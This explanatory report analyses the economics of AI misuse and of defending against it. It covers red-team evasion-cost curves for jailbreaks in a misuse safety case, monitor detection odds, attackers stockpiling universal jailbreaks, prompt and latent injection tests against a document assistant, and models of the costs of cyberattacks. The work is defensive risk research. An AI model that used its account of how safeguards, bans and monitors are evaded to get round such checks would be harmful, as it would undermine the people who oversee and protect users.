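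A cheaper exploit helps the attacker only if no other way in costs less, as in Schneier's attack tree. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with stolen credentials and 16% with phishing.

### When cheaper search helps the defender more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. Every flaw they fix lowers the attacker's average takings. In the search of 2,849 contracts, those takings were $1.30 per contract. The share of that money that defenders have to protect before the search stops paying depends on what the search costs:

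| Attacker's cost per contract | Share of the takings defenders must protect |
|---|---|
| $1.22 | 6% |
| $0.61 | 53% |
| $0.12 | 91% |
| $0.01 | 99% |

Cheaper search therefore helps the attacker unless defenders use it too. An owner who runs the attacker's model before releasing a contract should find many of the same flaws. If each run has an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, three runs leave a one-in-eight chance of missing it. At $1.22 each, the three runs cost the owner $3.66.

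The owner still has to repair the flaw, and how well models do this depends on the setting. In *BountyBench*, the coding agents repaired about 90% of the flaws and exploited between 32.5% and 57.5%. On the smart contracts in *CyberChainBench*, models were better at exploiting flaws than repairing them. The best model produced working repairs in 21.3% of cases, while the highest exploit score was 0.44 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but nearly always by also breaking the contract for ordinary users.

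People therefore have to check both the reports and the repairs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Mozilla has the staff for this. It later fixed 271 bugs that Mythos had found, and it made 423 security fixes in total in April 2026. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who would have to do the same work in their spare time.

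Small programs often have nobody to fix their flaws. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the Chrome extensions, one developer fixed the problem and none of the others replied. Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the makers of either flawed contract. A stranger rescued the money in one, and an attacker emptied the other. So cheaper search for flaws is most likely to cancel the attacker's gain on well-maintained software such as Firefox, and least likely to do so on the small programs that models have made worth attacking.

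A repair also protects only the people who install it. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 vulnerabilities that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025. For about 29% of them, the attacks began on or before the day the vulnerability appeared in the public catalogue. The other 71% were already public, so attackers didn't need to search for them. In those cases a model saves attackers the cost of building the exploit, and defenders can cancel that gain only by installing updates faster.

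## How can the model cover attackers who do not want money?

The model can cover these attackers if it measures time instead of money. Someone who wants to kill many people has no income to weigh against the costs, but does run out of patience, so a control that lengthens the project will make some attackers give up. In 2025, researchers turned this idea into a method for estimating how much harm a company's controls prevent. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires knowing how many people attempt such attacks and how long they persist.

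### Why a dollar return doesn't work

An attacker who wants mass harm takes no money from the victims, so the income in the profit equation is zero and the return is −100% whatever the attack costs. Taken literally, the equation implies that nobody attempts such attacks.

A defender could put a dollar value on what the attacker gets out of the attack, but the answer would then depend entirely on that value, and there is no market price to check it against. Having to spend $14,200 on a jailbreak would stop an attacker who values success at $10,000, but not one who values it at $10 million.

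Attackers who do not want money can still spend only what they have, but within that limit the price of a jailbreak may have little effect on them, since they don't expect to get the money back. Delay matters more, because every extra week gives them another chance to lose interest, get stuck or get caught.

Only the attacker's side of the calculation needs a new unit. The defender can still measure expected loss in deaths or dollars and ask how much of it a control prevents.

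### Measuring the evasion cost in days

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example is for a hypothetical company whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.

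Several of these researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that they wanted to help companies work out how strong their safeguards must be for a given level of risk. If a red team takes seven hours to get past the safeguards, a company can't decide whether to release the model from that result alone.

The company first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers the whole project. A red team then tries to get the model to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this the safeguard evasion cost curve.

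Account bans are tested separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red team and make the results erratic. In the main test, the company tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second red team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

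Suppose a ban costs two days. One red-teamer's invented results might look like this:

| Requests fulfilled | Days spent on jailbreaks | Bans so far | Evasion cost in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 60 | 14 | 2 | 18 |
| 120 | 24 | 3 | 30 |

The test also has to adjust the timing of repairs. The hypothetical company updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next update, but a novice couldn't benefit from that many answers in a day because the rest of the project also takes time. So during the test, the company makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

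Clymer and colleagues want the test to understate the evasion cost, so that any error makes the model look more dangerous than it is. They would hire skilled red-teamers, pay them for success and make sure they own no shares in the company. The red-teamers could choose the order of the requests, so they could start with the easiest, and they could buy jailbreaks on the black market. The company would then combine the individual curves and extend them beyond the range it tested.

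### From days to expected harm

The next step is to work out how many attackers the delay would stop. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk with this equation:

**R = a·D·∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt**

- R is the expected harm per year.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- T is the time an attacker is willing to invest, and f_T(t) describes how that time varies between attackers.
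- p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it.

The integral multiplies the share of attackers who spend each possible length of time by their chance of success, then adds up the results. Experts estimate a, D, the distribution of T, and p_none, the success curve for an attacker with no assistant. They use tests of the model's abilities to estimate p_pre, the curve for an attacker with the unguarded model.

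The controls shift the second curve to the right:

**p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)**

Here r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has made, Q is the number an attacker with the unguarded model makes per day, and E(r) is the evasion cost of getting r requests fulfilled. If we use the invented red-teamer's results and assume three requests a day, 120 requests take 40 days on the unguarded model. The controls add 30 days, so the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same chance of success.

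The uplift is the difference between the risk with the guarded model and the risk without any assistant:

**uplift = R_post − R_none**

Clymer and colleagues' equation for R_none uses p_pre where they evidently meant p_none, which they define but never use. As printed, the equation would give a negative uplift for controls that had any effect.

To complete the invented case, suppose ten people a year start such a project. The time they are willing to invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days, which means that the same fraction of those remaining gives up each day. An attacker who lasts for the required time has a 10% chance of success, and one who stops earlier has none. The project takes 100 days without the model, 40 with the unguarded model and 70 with the controls:

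| | Days required | Share of attackers who last that long | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 0.7% | 0.007 D |
| Unguarded model | 40 | 13.5% | 0.135 D |
| Model with controls | 70 | 3.0% | 0.030 D |

With the unguarded model, one attack succeeds every seven years or so on average. With the controls, it is one every 33 years, and without any model one every 148 years. The uplift falls from 0.129 D to 0.023 D, so the controls remove about 82% of it. (About half of these ten people quit within two weeks, so Clymer and colleagues wouldn't count their projects as attempts. They add no risk here either way.)

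The 82% doesn't depend on a or D, because both cancel out when one uplift is divided by the other. A company can therefore compare two controls by the share of uplift each removes without knowing how many terrorists there are or how much damage they would do, but it does need to know how patient they are. If the mean rises from 20 days to 40, the same controls remove only 68% of the uplift, and the remaining uplift is almost four times as large.

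Each extra day of evasion cost also achieves less than the one before:

| Evasion cost in days | Total days required | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 41% |
| 30 | 70 | 82% |
| 60 | 100 | 100% |
| 90 | 100, without the model | 100% |

Once evasion takes 60 days, making it take longer doesn't reduce the risk further, because the attacker can finish in 100 days without the model. The equation for p_post leaves out this option, so it would put the risk at 90 days of evasion below the risk with no model at all. That could be right if attackers wasted months on failed jailbreaks, but a cautious company wouldn't count on it.

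An average evasion time can also be misleading. Suppose half of the attackers get past the controls immediately and the other half need 60 days. The average is still 30 days, but the controls remove only 50% of the uplift instead of 82%. The company has to calculate the risk for each evasion time and then average the risks.

### How much does a seven-hour jailbreak slow anyone down?

Each evasion time that UK AISI has published is a single point on such a curve, because it measures how long an expert took to find one universal jailbreak. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the ten-minute jailbreak mentioned earlier was already public, while the seven-hour one required the team to develop a new attack. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest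 ChatGPT.

In the invented case, spending seven hours, or about one working day, on evasion removes only 5% of the uplift, because someone prepared to spend 40 days on a project will usually spend 41. Raising the evasion time from ten minutes to seven hours is a fortyfold improvement in the safeguard, but it hardly affects this attacker if the jailbreak keeps working afterwards.

If a novice needed ten days to find a first jailbreak, instead of the seven hours an expert needs, the controls would remove 41% of the uplift. Bans and repairs would add more time, because the attacker would have to jailbreak the model again after each daily repair. Davies, who worked on the safety case and leads UK AISI's red team, calls the time to a first jailbreak "a pretty rough metric".

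A safeguard that works badly against terrorists can still work well against less patient attackers, such as people who want a model to write abuse about a neighbour. Suppose these people are willing to spend half an hour on average. A ten-minute obstacle would stop more than a quarter of them, and a seven-hour one would stop practically all of them.

### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a company can make all of them cautious:

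1. A novice can cause large-scale harm only by spending at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would with an unguarded model, and simply spend more time evading the controls.
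6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

The most serious failure would be an attack that needs only a few requests. Suppose the ten most useful answers alone would cut the project from 100 days to 40. The invented red-teamer got ten answers in six days, so the attacker would need 46 days instead of 70, and the controls would remove 27% of the uplift. Clymer and colleagues accept that their safety case is hard to make for threats like this, and say the company couldn't respond in time if a universal jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

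The number of requests matters even more for monitoring. In a January 2024 proposal, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that a bioterrorist needs hundreds of answers. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is then 40% over ten requests and 99.4% over 100. These figures assume that the chance of detection is independent for each request, so they are too high if one jailbreak evades the monitor every time.

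Greenblatt thinks a handful of good answers probably wouldn't help a bioterrorist much, but says this could be a crux. A reader replied that a model with superhuman abilities in biology might make real progress on a very broad request. To settle this, a company has to find out how much a few answers from the unguarded model would help, which it can't learn by testing its safeguards.

The uplift model treats a ban as a delay of a few days, but under Greenblatt's proposal the company also checks passports and reports the attacker to the FBI, which may end the attempt. If the threat of being reported is credible, counting only the delay underestimates what bans and identity checks achieve. But even if each attacker has a 99.4% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of 200 gets through is about 70%. Greenblatt would therefore have the company close the service or tighten its controls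 substantially if there were more than three open investigations.

Shared jailbreaks undermine the third assumption. The average number of successes doesn't depend on whether attackers act independently, as long as the company has the right success curve for each attacker. But red-teamers who work alone may take 30 days to do what an attacker could do in an afternoon with someone else's jailbreak. If half of the attackers in the invented case get a jailbreak at no cost and the rest still need 30 days, the controls remove 41% of the uplift. This is why Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and black markets, and why their hypothetical company pays for jailbreaks, including ones a novice could afford.

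The second and fourth assumptions exclude some of the ways a model can increase harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack and finds uplift in seven. More attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage all contribute, and none dominates. If the model's release raised the number of attempts in the invented case from ten to 15, the uplift with controls would be about two-thirds larger. Controls could also reduce the number of attempts by discouraging people from starting, but holding a fixed omits this effect too.

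The fifth assumption fails if the attacker takes some of the requests elsewhere. Timm and colleagues warn that someone stopped by one model could look for another that will help. Suppose a rival's model, with no effective controls, cuts the invented project to 60 days. The risk is then 0.050 D however strong the first company's controls are, and making evasion take more than 20 days does not reduce it further.

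The choice of baseline therefore matters. The first company's guarded model adds no risk compared with a world that contains the rival's model, but the total risk is more than seven times what it would be without either model. If both companies' models required 60 days, each company could truthfully claim that its own model added no risk because the other existed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that OpenAI already takes other companies' behaviour into account through the idea of "marginal risk". They propose common minimum standards partly because one company's safeguards are less effective if others don't adopt similar ones.

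Controls can still be worth having even if a rival will catch up later. UK AISI calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Its report, which covers models released up to October 2025, put the gap between closed and open models at four to eight months.

The model also covers only novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientists and far more than $30,000. A group like that might need a language model less, but it could get past the controls faster and keep trying for years. To cover such attackers, a company would need separate curves and a red team with similar resources.

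### How long does the company have to respond?

A test before release can't show how long the safeguards will last. The hypothetical company in the safety case therefore keeps its red team working after release, and it promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within one month if it expects the risk to exceed a set limit. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless.

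In the simulation, attackers start at random times and progress at the speed the controls allow until the jailbreak appears. For each attacker already partway through, the program then finds the point at which someone using the unguarded model would have had the same chance of success. The attacker continues from there at the unguarded speed, so earlier progress is kept. With the parameters that Clymer and colleagues chose, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a one-month response is fast enough.

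The pseudo-code they print seems to contain an error. It counts the attacker's pre-jailbreak progress twice, so the chance of success doubles when the jailbreak appears and the risk rises too fast. If the program behind the published graph has the same error, the lag in their example should be longer than three months.

Other parameters can make it much shorter. In the invented case, suppose the controls slow every stage of the project equally, so that work that took seven days takes four once the jailbreak appears. Attackers near the end then finish at 1.75 times the previous rate, which immediately raises the annual risk from 0.030 D to 0.053 D. The risk keeps rising as people who started more recently finish, because fewer of them have given up. It passes 0.1 D after 17 days. If 0.1 D were the company's limit, a one-month response would be too slow.

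The company also has to notice the jailbreak. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post with a small model of its own, argues that attackers may save a good jailbreak for a more capable model. It assumes that a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every h months, and that its value grows by the same amount each time the models' capability doubles, which takes τ months. Under those assumptions, the attacker gets the most from waiting for:

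**best delay = h/ln 2 − τ**

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The post assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months, so a jailbreak with a half-life of three months is worth using almost immediately, while one with a half-life of a year is worth holding for 13 months. If attackers behave this way, a company that watches public forums and black markets will overestimate how well its safeguards work.

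Waiting for a better model is more plausible for an organised group than for the novices in the safety case. Someone who will give up after 20 days won't wait 13 months. But a group that has saved a jailbreak could release it to everyone at once, which is the event Clymer and colleagues simulate.

### Later models and missing inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their work "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. Cautious assumptions don't fully solve the problem of uncertainty, because a model that repeatedly overestimates the danger would burden companies unnecessarily and could lead people to ignore its warnings.

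Companies already use standards that depend on the attacker's persistence. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, requires safeguards that are robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Under the uplift model, a company would have to state how many days count as persistent and what share of attackers would keep trying for longer than that.

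Later researchers have put more effort into the other inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage. It records each estimate as a range and draws thousands of random combinations of values from those ranges to produce a range for the total risk. The uplift model could use the same technique. A company unsure whether attackers' average patience was 20 or 40 days would report that its controls remove between 68% and 82% of the uplift.

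Anterola and colleagues use a simpler formula that multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They then multiply the harm with AI by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. This multiplier is 1 for public API access, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. They chose the multipliers for illustration and say their evidence is weakest on the effect of release conditions. Evasion-cost curves could help fill that gap because they measure what an attacker has to do to get past a particular set of controls.

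For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. That is a serious problem for the uplift model, which was designed for such attacks and needs much of the same evidence. Calculating the share of uplift removed does not require a and D, which are probably the two hardest inputs to estimate. But it still requires estimates of how much time the unguarded model would save a novice, and how many novices would give up if they had to spend that time.

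## How do defenders calculate the return on a control?

Defenders calculate the return on a control by dividing the fall in their expected loss by the cost of the control. A return of 1 means the control just pays for itself. To work out the expected loss, defenders need to know how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. The most detailed example for a language model measures only how often attacks succeed, and its other figures are assumed or taken from other sources, so it is more useful for learning the method than for deciding what to buy.

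### An assistant that leaks its records

*Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) tested three controls on an assistant that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The attacker's target is the assistant, so the company that pays for the controls also bears the loss. When fraudsters misuse a chatbot, its provider pays for the controls but the fraud victims bear most of the loss, so the provider has to decide how much of that loss to count in the return.

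The documents held 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. When any lines matched a question closely enough, the assistant passed them to a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek R1 model, which wrote the answer. Otherwise, the model answered without the documents.

Moulton and colleagues attacked the assistant with Garak, a program that sends hostile prompts automatically and scores the responses. They used five kinds of attack:

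- Data leakage tries to extract the personal records.
- Latent injection hides instructions in the material that the assistant retrieves.
- Prompt injection puts the instructions in the user's own message.
- Attack generation has a second model write prompts meant to make the first one fail.
- Divergence tries to make the model repeat text that the attacker supplies.

The attacks were then repeated with each control in place. Access control checks whether the user is allowed to see the records. Redaction replaces names and numbers in the retrieved documents before the model reads them. Output guardrails block the finished answer if it breaks any rule on a list.

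| Attack | Attempts | Successes with no control | With access control | With redaction | With output guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Latent injection | 160 | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Prompt injection | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Attack generation | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Divergence | 180 | 138 | 146 | 138 | 143 |

To turn these counts into probabilities, Moulton and colleagues use Laplace's rule of succession:

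**chance of success = (s + 1)/(n + 2)**

Here, s is the number of successes and n is the number of attempts. The rule never gives 0% or 100%, because a limited test can't prove that an attack always works or never does. Fifty successes in 50 attempts give an estimate of 98.1%, and zero successes give 1.9%.

Each successful attack causes a loss drawn from a triangular distribution, which has a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. For data leakage, these are $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, based on IBM's 2024 report on the cost of breaches. A computer simulates each attack 10,000 times, randomly generating whether it succeeds and, if so, the size of the loss.

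Defenders can calculate the average loss without a simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its three values divided by three, which here is $185,000. Multiplying that by 98.1% gives an expected loss of about $181,400, compared with $181,223 in the simulation. The simulation is more useful for showing the risk of a very large loss. The chance of losing more than $250,000 to data leakage is about 28% without a control and about 0.5% with access control or redaction.

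Adding up the five attacks, and assuming that every control costs $30,000, gives these results:

| Control | Expected loss | Fall in expected loss | Return on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $313,712 | | |
| Access control | $18,966 | $294,746 | 9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $179,287 | 5.97 |
| Output guardrails | $312,256 | $1,456 | 0.05 |

The return of 0.05 for output guardrails is simulation noise. The guardrails didn't reduce the number of successes for any of the five attacks and slightly increased it for divergence, so the exact return is just below zero. Most of the apparent saving comes from data leakage, where the expected loss fell by $1,146 even though all 50 attempts succeeded with and without the guardrails. With losses this variable, an average of 10,000 draws is typically off by about $1,100.

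The guardrails block only what their rules describe. A rule against anything formatted like a social security number would presumably have caught many of the leaks. Moulton and colleagues suggest that better rules might help, so their result isn't a reason to reject output filters in general.

The small losses that remain with the better controls also need careful interpretation. Access control stopped every leak, but its expected loss from data leakage in the simulation is still $3,157. That figure comes entirely from Laplace's rule and the small number of attempts. If Moulton and colleagues had made 500 attempts and seen no leaks, it would have been about $370.

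### Does the ranking hold up?

Moulton and colleagues gave every control the same cost so that returns would differ only by effectiveness. Real costs would differ because access control needs someone to decide who may see each document and keep those permissions up to date, while redaction runs automatically. If redaction cost about $18,200 and access control still cost $30,000, their returns would be equal.

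Even then, access control would be the better purchase for a company that could afford it, because it would cost $11,800 more than redaction and prevent another $115,459 of losses. If redaction cost only $10,000, its return would be 17.9, compared with 9.83 for access control, but the extra $20,000 for access control would still return 5.8. A defender who has to choose one of the two should compare the extra cost with the extra losses prevented, because the ratio alone favours cheap controls.

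The returns also can't be added together, because Moulton and colleagues tested each control separately, and the return on a control depends on which controls the company already has. Once access control is in place, only $18,966 of expected loss remains, so a second control that costs $30,000 can't pay for itself. If the company installs redaction first, access control can still save about $115,000, a return of 3.8.

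A bigger problem is that the losses and the costs cover different periods. The expected loss is "per attack scenario", while the $30,000 is an annual cost. The published returns are therefore correct only if each of the five attacks happens once a year:

| How often the five attacks happen | Return on access control | Return on redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Once in 10 years | 0.98 | 0.60 |
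| Once a year | 9.83 | 5.97 |
| Once a month | 118 | 72 |

The frequency of attacks doesn't change the ranking of the controls here, but it determines whether either is worth buying. Access control pays for itself if a round of attacks happens at least about once every ten years, and redaction does if one happens at least every six.

The test of access control was also unrealistically favourable. Moulton and colleagues simulated it by making the records unreachable for everyone, but a real system has to give some people access. An attacker who has stolen an employee's password may have the employee's permissions. In the Verizon figures cited earlier, 22% of breaches began with stolen credentials. If 22% of attackers had an account with access, and the control did nothing against them, its return would fall from 9.83 to 7.7. At 39%, its return would be no higher than redaction's.

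For data leakage alone, Moulton and colleagues give returns of 5.94 for access control and 5.89 for redaction, and both controls stopped all 50 attempts. Access control leads overall because it also stopped all 500 prompt injections and most of the latent injections.

It's unclear why hiding the records would stop a prompt injection, since the instructions are in the user's message. In their method, Moulton and colleagues describe a control that hides the records and changes nothing else, but in their results they describe one that denies or rewrites unauthorised requests before they reach the model. The second version would explain the 500 failures, but it could also block harmless questions from people without permission. The return leaves out the cost of refusing honest users, since the test included none, and the cost of redacting a number that an employee needs.

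Finally, nobody redesigned the attacks to get past a particular control. All the returns are therefore for attackers who don't adapt.

### Estimating how often attacks happen

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes the frequency that the assistant study lacks. Together with its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it estimates the annual harm from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

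**annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

The nine models range from phishing by an amateur who has up to $1,000 to espionage by a leading state. Each starts with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no meaningful help. The most detailed published baseline covers small ransomware groups that break into companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

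No one has a register of such groups, so the researchers start with a larger population and narrow it down. They estimate that 700 criminal teams rent ransomware from others, and that about 200 of these are organised groups of around ten people. Of those 200, 80 target companies of the right size, and 32 of those both steal and encrypt data. About ten of the 32 get in by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. The researchers put the plausible range at one to 40 groups, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, most likely 200.

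An attempt succeeds only if every step works. The baseline chances show how much a control at each step could achieve:

| Step | Chance of success | Fall in ransom payments if a control takes off ten percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 17% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 14% |
| Spread to other computers | 65% | 15% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% | 13% |
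| Get the victim to pay | 30% | 33% |

These chances multiply to 3.3%. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would collect about 66 ransoms, or $6.6 million at roughly $100,000 each. This rough calculation leaves out victims' recovery costs and steps that nearly always succeed. For comparison, LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, took about $91 million from American victims in under three and a half years.

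Lowering an attack step's success rate by ten percentage points reduces the attacker's expected income most at the step that already fails most often. Good backups make victims less likely to pay, and could therefore reduce ransom income more than an equal improvement at any other step. But they wouldn't stop the criminals from publishing stolen data, and the company would still have to pay for recovery.

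These totals cover all attacks of this type, but a company needs to know how often it will be attacked itself. If the 2,000 attempts were spread evenly over 100,000 companies, each would face one every 50 years. If attacks on a document assistant were that rare, the return on access control would be only 0.20.

### How much does AI add, and to which factor?

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers start from two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. They choose tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts how many groups of attackers there would be, and how likely each step of an attack would be to succeed, if attackers had a model that could solve each task. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, then discussed and revised their answers. A language model playing five different experts answered for all nine types of attack. For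 the ransomware attacks, which both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did.

The researchers divide the effect of AI into three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the increase in the chance of success. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attempts, whether by new attackers or existing ones. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims.

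With the best models of October 2025, efficacy rose for seven of the nine attacks. Volume rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. The evidence for target uplift was weak. AI increased the number of ransomware groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. More attackers targeted large electricity networks, but successful attacks rose less there than on smaller networks.

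Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase in total harm, but defenses against it shouldn't necessarily get the most money, because the added harm also depends on how large the crime already was. If AI triples a $10 million crime, it adds $20 million of harm. If it increases a $1 billion crime by a tenth, it adds $100 million.

The researchers also use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a result among its causes, to calculate how much each of the four factors contributes. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 50%, attempts per attacker by 20% and damage by 10%, and doubles the chance of success. Harm then almost quadruples. The chance of success accounts for 50% of the increase, the number of attackers for 29%, attempts for 13% and damage for 7%.

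No single factor dominates across the nine attacks, but attempts per attacker never came first, because the simulated experts expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. Among the steps of an attack, breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage gained the most overall, but the order varied widely between attacks.

These shares show where AI helps attackers, which may not be where a control works best. In the invented case, damage accounts for only 7% of the increase, but a control that halves the damage still halves the harm. A control that halves the chance of success does the same, so the defender should fund whichever is cheaper.

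The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions but consider them useful for setting priorities. Their models also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI, so they can't yet give the return on a jailbreak classifier or an account ban. The researchers suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. That multiplier should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because an attacker whom a chatbot refuses can still attack without it:

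**harm with controls = H₀ + g(H₁ − H₀)**

Annual harm with controls in place is H₀ + g(H₁ − H₀), where H₀ is the annual harm without AI, H₁ is the harm when every attacker has full access, and g is the share of attackers who get past the controls. Suppose AI doubles the $6.6 million in ransoms to $13.2 million, and a provider's controls stop half of the attackers from using it. The total falls to $9.9 million, so the controls prevent $3.3 million in harm. If they cost $1 million a year, they return $3.30 for each dollar spent. Multiplying the whole $13.2 million by a half would double the apparent return, because it would credit the controls with preventing ransoms that attackers would collect without AI.

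### Looking for the most expensive stages

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could greatly reduce the attacker's cost for stages of an attack that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on expert skill. They propose measuring how AI changes the price of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation.

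Researchers studied more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven representative types of attack. They then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that use at least 10% of an attack's resources. AI can save an attacker the most resources at these stages, and a defender may have the best opportunity to disrupt the attack there.

Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. For each stage, they estimated the days of work and the direct expenses, and Rodriguez and colleagues valued the work at $500,000 a year. These are the average shares of the total cost:

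| Stage | What the attacker does | Average share of cost | Cases where it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19.2% | 7 of 13 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malicious program | 35.9% | 9 |
| Delivery | Gets the program to the target | 8.3% | 4 |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 9.8% | 4 |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 3.2% | 2 |
| Command and control | Sends instructions to the program | 6.4% | 3 |
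| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 17.6% | 5 |

AI can save no more on a stage than that stage's share of the attack's total cost. Making weaponization free would cut the cost of the average attack by 36%, while making command and control free would cut it by only 6%. An attack could become ten times cheaper only if AI reduced the cost of nearly every stage.

The next step is to test whether a model can do the expensive work. Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% for avoiding detection, 30% for writing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. They conclude from the high score on avoiding detection that AI could help intruders stay hidden, mainly during installation and command and control.

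But those two stages together make up less than a tenth of the average cost. If we assume, very roughly, that AI cuts each stage's cost by the share of related tasks it can solve, help with malware would cut the cost of the whole attack by 11%, help with avoiding detection by 4%, with reconnaissance by 2% and with exploitation by less than 1%. On this measure, help with malware is the biggest concern, even though the model scored higher on avoiding detection.

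A solved challenge doesn't show how much time an attacker would save, so these percentages are only illustrative. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far behind current models. The cost shares should stay accurate longer because they describe attacks without AI, and a defender could combine them with new test results.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose judging a control by how much cost it adds back to an AI-assisted attack. This measure would show which control makes the attacker's work hardest, but not how many attacks that control would prevent, because that also depends on the attackers' budgets and motives.

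### What should a defender fund first?

The three methods rank different things, so they can lead a defender to different controls:

| Method | What it ranks | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Moulton and colleagues | Controls by loss prevented per dollar | Access control on sensitive documents |
| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Factors and steps by how much AI increases them | Depends on the attack, but most often controls on breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage |
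| Rodriguez and colleagues | Stages by how much AI reduces their cost | Controls on malware and reconnaissance by cost share, or detection of hidden intruders by test score |

Only the first method gives a return, because only Moulton and colleagues include the cost of a control, though they assume that cost. The other two help a defender find where a control might be worth testing.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that likelihood, which it uses in place of the DeepMind framework's cost, can reveal bottlenecks just as well as cost and may apply to more kinds of risk. But a stage can be expensive and still almost always succeed. Some of the nine risk models give preparation and reconnaissance a 100% chance of success because an attack can't begin without them. In the DeepMind study, weaponization and reconnaissance account for 55% of the average cost. A defender who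 looked only for steps that often fail could overlook more than half of what the attacker spends.

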